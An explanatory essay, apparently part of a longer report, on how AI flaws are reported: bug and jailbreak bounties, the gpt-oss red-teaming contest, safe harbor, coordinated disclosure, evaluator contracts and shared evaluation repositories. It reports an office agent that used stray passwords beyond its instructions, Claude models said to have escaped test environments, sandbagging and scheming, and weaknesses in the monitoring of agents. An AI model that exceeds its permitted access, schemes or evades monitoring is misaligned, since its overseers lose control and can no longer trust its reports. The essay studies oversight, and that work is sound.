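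The stray-password finding doesn't fit any of these programs well, because the agent exceeded its instructions without an attacker or any other outside influence. OpenAI might accept it as another potentially harmful action by an agent, if the researcher could show plausible and material harm. Google would probably consider it an alignment issue. It falls outside Anthropic's bounty because it has nothing to do with biological threats. Microsoft might classify it as "AI derived harm", which earns no reward.

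Anthropic also runs a bounty for ordinary security flaws, according to its *Voluntary commitments*, and in May 2026 it moved its vulnerability disclosure program into that bounty. People outside the invited program can submit universal jailbreaks through a form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). This form, too, is only for jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats.

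### Why developers exclude most harmful answers

Google gave three reasons in 2024 for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Duplicates are difficult to identify, so Google can't easily decide who reported a jailbreak first. There may also be an infinite number of jailbreaks for any model, and preventing them all may be impossible.

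The argument about sessions works for rude language but not for weapons, because a user who persuades a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous could harm people who have never used the product. Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for jailbreaks in this area. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which ran from April to June, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful questions and free access to the model and the classifiers (automated filters) that protect it, then pays more for more detailed and accurate answers.

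Fixed questions also help with duplicates, because judges no longer have to put a value on every odd prompt submitted. But the method leaves out most harms that are worse than rudeness and less severe than biological weapons. For example, bad mental-health advice can injure the user, and neither company has a standing bounty for it. Longpre and Appel urged developers in 2025 to extend their bounties from security to safety and trustworthiness. OpenAI's new program partly does this, since it covers harmful actions by agents but generally not harmful answers.

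In its program's first year, Google received over 140 reports on generative AI and paid just over $50,000. In 2025 it paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities, according to heise's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. That was about 5% of all its bounty payments. A single invited event in Tokyo accounted for over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. These payments are good evidence that money attracts people who look for security flaws in AI products. We can learn little from them about harmful answers, because Google's main program doesn't pay for those.

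### OpenAI's gpt-oss competition

OpenAI accepted a much wider range of failures in August 2025, when it released the gpt-oss open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unknown failures in the smaller of the two models, gpt-oss-20b, through a competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. It suggested that entrants look for deception, reward hacking, sabotage, evaluation awareness and other behaviours that bounties rarely cover.

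Each entrant could submit up to five issues, with a written explanation and data that others could use to reproduce them. Judges from OpenAI and other AI laboratories assessed how severe and broad the harm was, how novel and reproducible the finding was, and how insightful the method was. OpenAI promised to publish a report afterwards, along with an open set of evaluations built from the validated findings. This is more open than most bounties, whose results developers usually keep private.

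The judging rules rewarded novelty, which makes sense if the aim is to discover new kinds of failure, but a well-known weakness that still harms many users would score badly. Severity and insight are also matters of opinion, and some of the judges worked for OpenAI, whose model was being tested. Including judges from other laboratories reduced this conflict of interest, but they also worked for developers and may have shared OpenAI's assumptions about which failures matter. The cap of five issues kept the workload down, but it also encouraged entrants to leave out useful but unspectacular findings.

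The competition also couldn't fix the copies already in use. OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT for everyone at once, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The findings could help OpenAI train later models and help companies that use gpt-oss add their own filters. Entrants had an advantage over people who test an online service, because they could run the model on their own computers under a permissive licence, with no account for OpenAI to close.

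### Safe harbor

Testing an online model is legally riskier. The bans on reverse engineering and automatic data collection mentioned earlier can cover an ordinary test that sends a model thousands of prompts. Many terms of service also forbid users to bypass safeguards, which is what a jailbreak test tries to do. In the United States, a tester may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which restricts bypassing technical protections.

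Safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under its rules. Microsoft promises not to take civil or criminal action, or notify law enforcement, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty terms. It treats research that follows those terms as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and waives any DMCA claim against testers for bypassing the protections on products covered by the bounty. It also waives any restrictions in its other site policies that conflict with the research, but only for the purposes of the bounty. Microsoft does not explicitly promise to keep the tester's account open, although this last waiver should remove the most obvious reason for closing it.

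Microsoft's promise does not bind anyone else. If the office agent were a Microsoft product and the researcher ran her test on a hosting company's server without permission, the hosting company could still sue her. Microsoft says it would make it known that she had followed its policy, but it doesn't offer to defend her or pay her legal costs. It won't give her name to an affected company without her written permission, though a court could order it to share information.

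Microsoft also reserves the sole right to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith. Longpre and Appel propose a standard more favorable to testers, in which a developer commits to taking no legal action unless there is evidence that the tester broke its rules of engagement. Under Microsoft's version, a cautious tester has to ask first, as Microsoft advises. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to probe a login system, but it is less practical for an academic who doesn't know in advance which of 10,000 prompts will produce something harmful.

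A person who tests OpenAI's models for harmful answers has some legal protection even though she can't claim a bounty. On its security bounty page, OpenAI refuses to pay for jailbreaks or accept reports of them, but it extends safe harbor to research on model issues that follows the bounty's policy. The tester must use only her own accounts, avoid other people's data and keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorizes their release. She loses the protection if she uses threats or extortion. It is less clear whether Microsoft's safe harbor covers such a person, because it refers throughout to research under the bounty program, and the bounty excludes content issues.

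### What the EU code requires

Developers can sign and follow the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

Signatories agree to monitor these models after release. The code gives user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties as examples of how to do this, so a developer can comply without offering a bounty. Signatories also agree to tell users and other companies about any existing direct channels for reporting serious incidents. The copyright chapter is stricter and requires a contact point where rights holders can lodge complaints.

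The code is also stricter about protecting evaluators. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. Closing an evaluator's account as punishment would presumably count as technical retaliation. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer can't use it to delay publication beyond 30 business days after learning of the findings. The code allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

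This protects publication much better than a typical bounty does. But the developer sets the criteria for evaluators and decides who meets them, so someone who never applied and finds a failure while using a chatbot at home may not be protected. The code's focus on systemic risk also makes it less useful to a tester who reports that a model gives bad advice to people with eating disorders.

### Should AI adopt coordinated disclosure?

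In software security, coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after an agreed delay. The argument for using it in AI runs as follows:

1. The finder has found a definite flaw, so she and the developer can agree on whether it is still there.
2. The developer can remove the flaw, or make it much harder to exploit.
3. Users are safer if the finder keeps the details private until the developer has done this.
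4. The finder can reach everyone who needs to make a repair.
5. The finder should therefore tell those people first and publish later.

All four premises are usually easier to defend for ordinary software than for AI models.

#### Is there a definite flaw?

OpenAI says on its security bounty page that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google says that people configure and instruct these systems in ordinary language, which makes it harder to define a valid bug. Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a failure even from a well-written report with a clear video. When this happens, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure occurs only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

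The best reply is that a failure rate on a stated set of prompts is definite enough, because the developer can measure it again after a fix. The biological bounties work similarly, with fixed questions and a rule for success. The reply is less convincing for sycophancy or bad advice, because the developer may not accept the tester's standard for a wrong answer.

#### Can the developer repair it?

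A developer can make jailbreaks rarer, slower or easier to detect, even though blocking a single one may achieve very little if there are infinitely many. Security teams already treat problems that they can't remove completely in a similar way. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, where a loophole needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature. The usual response to an abuse risk is to keep the feature and add protections against large-scale misuse.

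In the first year of Google's program, about one in six of the 140 reports on generative AI (around 23) led a product team to make a change. Google found a similar rate across its wider bounty program. This suggests that AI products can fit into an ordinary bounty program, but Google had excluded jailbreaks, which are the hardest cases.

A partial repair also leaves it unclear when the finder can publish. Microsoft requires her to keep quiet until it has fixed the flaw, and withdraws the bounty if she sets a deadline. If the company can only reduce the flaw, she could wait indefinitely. A limit such as the EU code's 30 business days solves this problem because it starts when the developer learns of the findings, regardless of when the repair is finished.

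#### Does a delay protect users?

There is a strong case for delaying publication when the details would help an attacker. A jailbreak that reliably produces instructions for a biological weapon should stay private while the developer works on its safeguards. Even then, delay is less useful if other people are likely to find the same method. If an attacker has a 10% chance each month of discovering it independently, the chance over three months is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Delay protects hardly anyone if the method is already circulating on a public forum.

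Many AI failures happen without an attacker. When a chatbot encourages a delusion or invents a drug dose, the user is at risk and a public warning could help them immediately, while secrecy mostly protects the developer's reputation. The delay before publication should therefore depend on how dangerous the details are, with a long delay for weapons and little or none for bad advice. Someone who finds a failure can also publish a warning about the behaviour while withholding the prompts that cause it.

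Some common waiting periods also exist for a reason that doesn't apply to online models. Microsoft recommends that finders wait at least 30 days after a fix before they discuss a flaw, so that customers have time to update their software. When a developer repairs a model on its own servers, users don't have to install anything. However, some copies of downloaded models may never receive an update.

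Developers also differ in how much control over publication they claim. Google's slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence". It requires time to repair a flaw before it will pay a reward, but says it doesn't try to control what people disclose afterwards. OpenAI wants people who report flaws to wait for its authorization before publishing. But when OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lets it go ahead and publish if timelines shift or if the two sides differ materially over severity or patching. Outsiders who report flaws to OpenAI could reasonably ask for the same exception.

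#### Can one developer fix it?

As with the office agent, someone who finds a flaw may not know which company to tell. Microsoft tells people who find vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model to report them directly to OpenAI, but a Copilot user may not be able to tell whether the fault lies in the model or in Microsoft's software around it. Rival models may also share the flaw, so if the user tells only one developer and its repair becomes public, attackers may try the same method on the other models.

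Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center. A finder would send it one standard AI Flaw Report, and the center would pass the report to the affected companies, including model developers, data providers, hosting services and app makers. For sensitive flaws, it would set a publication date and handle requests for more time. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has played a similar role for ordinary software for decades, coordinating reports between companies.

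The center would need to know which products use which models. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that cataloguing this is difficult because companies often build a model into a product without telling the public. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. The center could reduce these risks by first sending a description of the flaw and a way to test for it, and sharing the working attack only with companies that need it to fix the flaw.

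A reporting center would also have to settle disagreements about when to publish. One developer might fix the failure in a week while another asked for six months, and publishing before the second fix would expose that developer's users. Always waiting for the slowest developer would remove much of the pressure on it to act. A fixed deadline with extensions only for specific dangers seems the better rule, and a center could enforce it more easily than a lone tester who hopes to keep her access to all the companies' models.

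## Private reporting under contract and the right to publish

An evaluator under contract has a reader for her report from the start. She can often test a model before its release, and the developer may pay her. In return, she usually has to let the developer review anything she wants to share with others. Government institutes get similar early access through voluntary agreements with developers.

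### What evaluators get before release

Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside laboratories early checkpoints and some of its own test results. Those testing for cyber and biological risks had versions with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

Comparing the two versions helps a tester find what needs repair. If the protected model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, she can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards held it back. If the unprotected version gives a full answer, only the safeguards keep the instructions from users, and the developer knows to strengthen them. Reading the chain of thought helps with failures that don't show in the answer. OpenAI says this allowed assessors to identify cases of sandbagging or scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its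 developer didn't intend.

Evaluators often have little time to use this access. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that they often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. If an evaluator has ten days and spends seven testing, the developer has three days to reproduce a failure, repair it and test again. That may be enough time to add a filter or change an instruction, but probably not to retrain the model. Evaluators can give developers more time by sending findings before they finish testing. METR's Lucas Sato says METR shared an interim report on GPT-5 with OpenAI on August 1, 2025, the month OpenAI released the model.

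Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments" to catch problems that arise earlier in development. Outsiders would examine intermediate checkpoints, training tasks, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Suppose the office agent learned to use stray passwords because some of its training tasks rewarded finishing the job by any means. Tests of the final checkpoint would reveal this behavior, but only the training records would show which tasks to remove.

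Government testers may keep testing a system after its release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the product was built, and later attacked the released system, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats major changes to a released system, such as connecting a model to web search, as reasons to test, along with outside developments, such as the discovery of a new way around safeguards. Any of these can make an earlier result out of date.

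Evaluators sometimes keep their test prompts secret from the developer. MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks, administers its AILuminate test privately and holds prompts in reserve. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind staff members, who wrote in an accompanying post that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hidden prompts protect a score from contamination, but an engineer can't reproduce a failure without the prompt that caused it, so an evaluator who wants failures fixed has to share at least some of those prompts.

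### What evaluators hand back

The content of a private report depends on the job. A laboratory that runs its own tests returns a judgment about what the model can do, with evidence. OpenAI asked biology specialists for something less formal. The specialists tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model, then filled in surveys about how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. They also noted where the model gave detailed, step-by-step help and where it gave only a summary. These notes are probably more useful to an engineer than the scores, because they identify the dangerous part of an answer.

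Outsiders can review a developer's methods and recommend changes. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be more dangerous to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. It changed its training process in response, and published a record of which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The public can therefore see both the advice and the response, although OpenAI wrote the record.

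In September 2026, OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to examine "safety claims", which are specific assertions about a model that evidence can test. Each claim should state its assumptions and limits. A Russian summary, *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), lists practical advice on repairs as one of OpenAI's seven principles. Developers would also get time to fix the problems found before publication and could request redactions.

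### Three separate rights

An evaluator's "freedom to report" combines the right to tell the developer, the right to tell the public, and the right to say that something was withheld. A contract can grant any of these without the others, though people often speak of them as one right.

Suppose an evaluator tests ten safeguards and four of them fail. She gives the developer a full report, and its engineers start work on all four. The developer then removes three of the failures from the public version. Readers see one failure among seven safeguards, or 14%, when the true figure is 40%. If the evaluator is allowed to say that the developer removed three results, readers can work out that between one and four of the ten safeguards failed. They still don't know which other safeguards failed, so an attacker learns very little.

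When a developer publishes an evaluator's findings, it decides which ones are relevant, so an evaluator who disagrees needs her own right to publish. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers and said that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

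### OpenAI's contract clauses

In November 2025, OpenAI published three example clauses from its agreements with outside assessors, but no complete contract. The clauses have different terms, so they may not all apply to the same assessor.

The publication clause lets an evaluator use her work non-commercially for research, academic publication and education, as long as she doesn't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. She must also submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before any publication or disclosure. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those grounds or set a deadline for its answer. By contrast, the EU code's procedure for independent external evaluators normally limits a developer's delay to 30 business days.

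OpenAI's definition of confidential information covers its unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model is unreleased if the general public can't use it on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. The definition also includes "versions and snapshots" of models, which matters for reports about repairs.

Suppose the researcher in the password case has a contract and runs her 50 trials on a checkpoint in June. The developer repairs the agent and releases a different version in July. Because the June checkpoint was never released, her ten failing transcripts apparently remain confidential. If she repeats the trials on the July version and finds no failures, she may find it easier to publish that result than the earlier failures, because the July version is public. This makes it hard for outsiders to learn whether private reports improve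 models, since they need results from both before and after the repair. The same restriction would apply to tests of a helpful-only version that the developer never releases.

The confidentiality clause is broader, forbidding the evaluator to disclose any of her work product or the terms of the agreement. If she suspected that a rival's agent would misuse passwords in the same way, she would need permission to send the rival her report. The clause exempts information that is already public, that she already had, or that she lawfully obtained from someone else.

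The remaining clause is less strict. Its restrictions end after two years, except those on trade secrets. A researcher can publish non-commercial or academic results from a publicly available version without approval, and can make disclosures required by law or a court order. The researcher could therefore publish her July trials immediately. She could publish the June trials two years after the disclosure, unless they contained a trade secret, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

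None of the three clauses grants a right to say that OpenAI withheld something, but in practice the company has allowed it. Sato listed the redactions from METR's GPT-5 report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. His list is useful because it describes the missing material without revealing it.

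### METR's agreements with four companies

METR negotiated more freedom for an exercise that ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about the whole industry. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response.

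Each company could still decide which of its own non-public facts METR could publish. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it acknowledges was subjective. It removed several interesting details that supported its main claims and didn't mark where it had done so. Readers therefore know that METR stands by its conclusions, but they can't tell how much evidence is missing.

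Any company could also leave without METR announcing it, as long as it left before approving the use of its information. If the companies with the worst results had done so, the public report would have made the industry look safer than it was. METR allowed this partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Omitting claims that the evidence doesn't support is ordinary caution, but readers can't check METR's judgment about which claims to omit.

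### The METR and Redwood pilot

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including its monitoring of AI agents.

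OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out in October, and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose the redactions. They said the pilot was not intended to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

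Under these terms, OpenAI's engineers got what they needed. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, although METR and Redwood had not verified this. There was also a good reason to keep parts of the report private, since details of how an agent could escape monitoring might help someone do it. But that doesn't justify a ban on mentioning redactions, because a sentence saying that OpenAI had removed two technical passages would not have helped an attacker.

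The same organizations had better terms that summer for their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) were able to state that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they noted. But the investigators had only six days on site, which wasn't enough time to read all the evidence themselves. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

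### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire differ in scope and length. Assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to an NPR story carried by WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI's protocols also cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and periods for responsible disclosure.

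Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will assess four claims, which the newsletter writer Zvi quotes:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

One clear case would disprove the claim about internal use, so Apollo could easily test it with enough access to the records. The claim about strong evaluations is harder to disprove, because OpenAI could reply that a test wasn't realistic or that the model's behaviour didn't amount to subversion.

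Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it supports a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Of the arrangements described here, this one has the clearest statement of an evaluator's right to say that something was withheld.

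Apollo's terms are stricter about conversations with staff. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it may also keep some decisions from the public because an employee's account is the only evidence of them.

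METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from rewards. It can choose its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, monitoring logs, and records of the model's attempts at tasks. METR had proposed a broader survey, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. The two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

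Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check models' alignment after post-training. Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public. The 2025 publication clause contained a similar restriction, but OpenAI could lift that one by giving written permission.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Zvi thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". That is a fair description, but such work may lead to fixes sooner than a public assessment would, because the findings go to the people training the model.

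The following table compares the rights in the arrangements with the clearest terms.

| Arrangement | Telling the developer | Telling the public | Saying that something was withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract clauses, 2025 | Part of the contracted work | With written approval, though one clause exempts results from public versions | No right in the published clauses |
| METR's exercise with four companies, early 2026 | A private report to each company | No approval of the report, but each company controlled its own non-public facts | Only for redactions that METR considered highly relevant, and not for withdrawals |
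| METR and Redwood pilot, summer 2026 | A 61-page report | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | No independent right |
| Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, November 2026 | Direct work with OpenAI's researchers | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality | Yes, including any refusal to confirm what staff said |

### What Anthropic has promised

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on September 18, 2026, it said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, follow the decisions that shape a model, and speak directly to staff. They could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and give the public a more informed account of risks. But Anthropic said no standards existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

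The partnership is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic can use other evaluators, and Accenture can work for other developers. This could help with flaws that several companies' models share, because Accenture might recognize a problem at one developer that it had already seen at another. Its contracts would determine whether it could tell the second developer about the first. A confidentiality clause like OpenAI's would forbid such disclosure without permission.

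METR, which later got employee-like access at Anthropic, has also been investigating incidents in which Claude models broke out of test environments and into real organizations' systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposed approach, which includes interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. It also notes that developers still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what they publish.

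### The dispute over employee-like access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics said the November agreements fell well short of that. Zvi welcomed the four assessors but noted that the projects were short, that OpenAI limited whom they could talk to, and that none was assigned to check whether the company followed its own safety practices.

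Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She also objected to the interview rules. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. For example, an engineer may know that a test has been failing for months, but an assessor wouldn't know to ask for the results.

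Three former OpenAI safety researchers made similar criticisms. According to Zvi, OpenAI had recently fired all three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three had reasons to be angry with OpenAI, but they had also seen firsthand how it worked with outsiders. Their main factual point, that outsiders get narrower access than employees, is consistent with the terms Apollo published.

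Developers have real secrets to protect, and CNA reports that they worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Mother Jones quotes Apollo's announcement that OpenAI may withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". OpenAI also says it could not share confidential information with assessors without non-disclosure agreements. Similarly, employees may speak less frankly in interviews if any casual remark could appear in a public report.

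These arguments support limits on publication more strongly than limits on access. If an assessor already works on a company device under a confidentiality agreement, letting her read more messages adds some risk of a leak, but the contract still restricts what she can publish. The argument about frankness is in fact a reason to allow private conversations. An engineer will probably be more guarded with an evaluator if management knows they are talking, especially after her employer has fired colleagues over dealings with outsiders.

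OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they can use an established process to get company statements about things they learn informally. These arrangements may work well if OpenAI agrees quickly and often. Assessors could usefully publish the number of requests it refuses.

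Giving evaluators the same access as employees would not secure their right to publish, because employees usually can't publish what they see. An evaluator under the same duty of secrecy could help engineers fix a model but couldn't tell the public what they had found.

### Money and other conflicts of interest

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in money or model credits, though some decline it. It says no payment depends on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to give a favourable verdict, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be agreeable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

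Refusing payment doesn't completely remove this incentive. METR accepts nothing from AI companies except free use of their products, but it says that this free use and its work with unreleased models encourage it to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess.

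Accenture has a more direct commercial interest. Besides its fee for the evaluation, it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. A harsh report could damage a product that Accenture helps sell. Faculty, the Accenture business leading the evaluation, might be able to work independently of the sales staff, but readers would need evidence of that.

Apollo Research refuses work that would misrepresent its research, and it bars staff from evaluating any organization in which they have a financial interest. This recusal rule deals with an employee who owns shares in a developer, but it can't help when the evaluator as a whole depends on the developer for access.

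### Which conditions help repairs, and which build trust

More than 100 researchers and others published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. Its five conditions apply to every company that develops the most capable models. They affect repairs and public trust differently.

| Minimum condition | Value for repairs | Value for public trust |
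|---|---|---|
| Independence, full editorial control and disclosure of conflicts | Limited, since a paid contractor can still describe a flaw accurately | High, since readers need to know who influenced the conclusions |
| Several expert organizations, free to say where they disagree | High, since each may find failures that the others miss | High, since disagreement shows how uncertain the findings are |
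| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with limited redactions | Mostly indirect, through pressure to act on public findings | High, since readers can judge the evidence and see its limits |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | High, since evaluators can report embarrassing failures without losing their funding | High, since readers have less reason to suspect self-censorship |
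| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | High, since evaluators can trace a failure to its cause | High, if they can also publish what they find |

The independence condition rules out "other significant commercial business" between an evaluator and the company. On a plain reading, Accenture doesn't meet it. Accenture may still be good at finding failures for Anthropic's engineers, who can check each one themselves. The conflict of interest matters much more when Accenture reports that a model is safe, because the public can't check for itself.

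The openness condition would allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Apollo's terms come fairly close to meeting it, since OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The METR and Redwood pilot did not meet it, because only OpenAI received the full findings. The forum also wants evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board. This could help get failures fixed when the team that receives a report has a reason to delay the fix, for example because it would postpone a release.

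Apollo limits access to sensitive information to as few people as practical. This could persuade a developer to share more with Apollo, which would help in fixing failures. It helps public trust less, because fewer of Apollo's own staff can check the evidence behind a conclusion.

If a developer would accept only one change to its contracts, earlier and longer access would probably help most in getting failures fixed, since even a well-informed evaluator can't do much three days before release. The easiest way to improve public trust would be to give evaluators the right to list redactions by number and general subject. METR's list for GPT-5 shows that they can do this without revealing secrets.

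An evaluator whose contract ends before the developer finishes a repair can't test it, and the public has only the developer's word that it worked. Transluce's first assessment at OpenAI lasts six weeks. The two organizations plan a second of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

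## Shared repositories of evaluations

An evaluation repository is a shared collection of tests that people submit in a common format so that others can run them. Most repositories are public, so anyone with access to a model can download a test and run it. If an evaluator has shared her test this way, the developer can rerun it on the repaired model, even though she can't after her contract ends.

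People often confuse evaluation repositories with leaderboards, repositories of results and incident databases. Suppose a chatbot tells people with nut allergies that marzipan is safe to eat. An evaluation repository would hold questions about allergies and a rule for scoring the answers, which an engineer needs to run the test again. A leaderboard would rank models by their scores. A repository of results would store the scores themselves, ideally with the model version and harness used for each one. An incident database would record that a diner went to hospital after taking the chatbot's advice.

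A single failure report about marzipan shows that one version of one model gave a bad answer to a particular prompt. A submitted evaluation can cover a whole class of failures, such as allergens hidden behind the name of a dish, and the developer can run it on every new checkpoint without contacting the finder. Rival developers can run it too, which helps because finders often tell only one company. However, an evaluation usually arrives without the original transcripts or any sign of urgency, and no particular person has to read it.

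### Submitting a test to OpenAI Evals

OpenAI opened its Evals repository when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. In the launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI wrote that it was releasing the software "to allow anyone to report shortcomings in our models". The company already used Evals to find weaknesses in its models and to keep old weaknesses from returning. It hoped outsiders would add tests for as many kinds of failure as possible, and it provided an example with ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong.

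A contributor began with a data file. According to OpenAI's guide (Spice AI hosts a copy), each line of the file is one test item, with a prompt and, for the simplest tests, one or more correct answers. The contributor then wrote a short configuration file with the test's name, version, data location and scoring template. Anyone who changed a test had to change its version, so that people wouldn't compare scores from different sets of questions.

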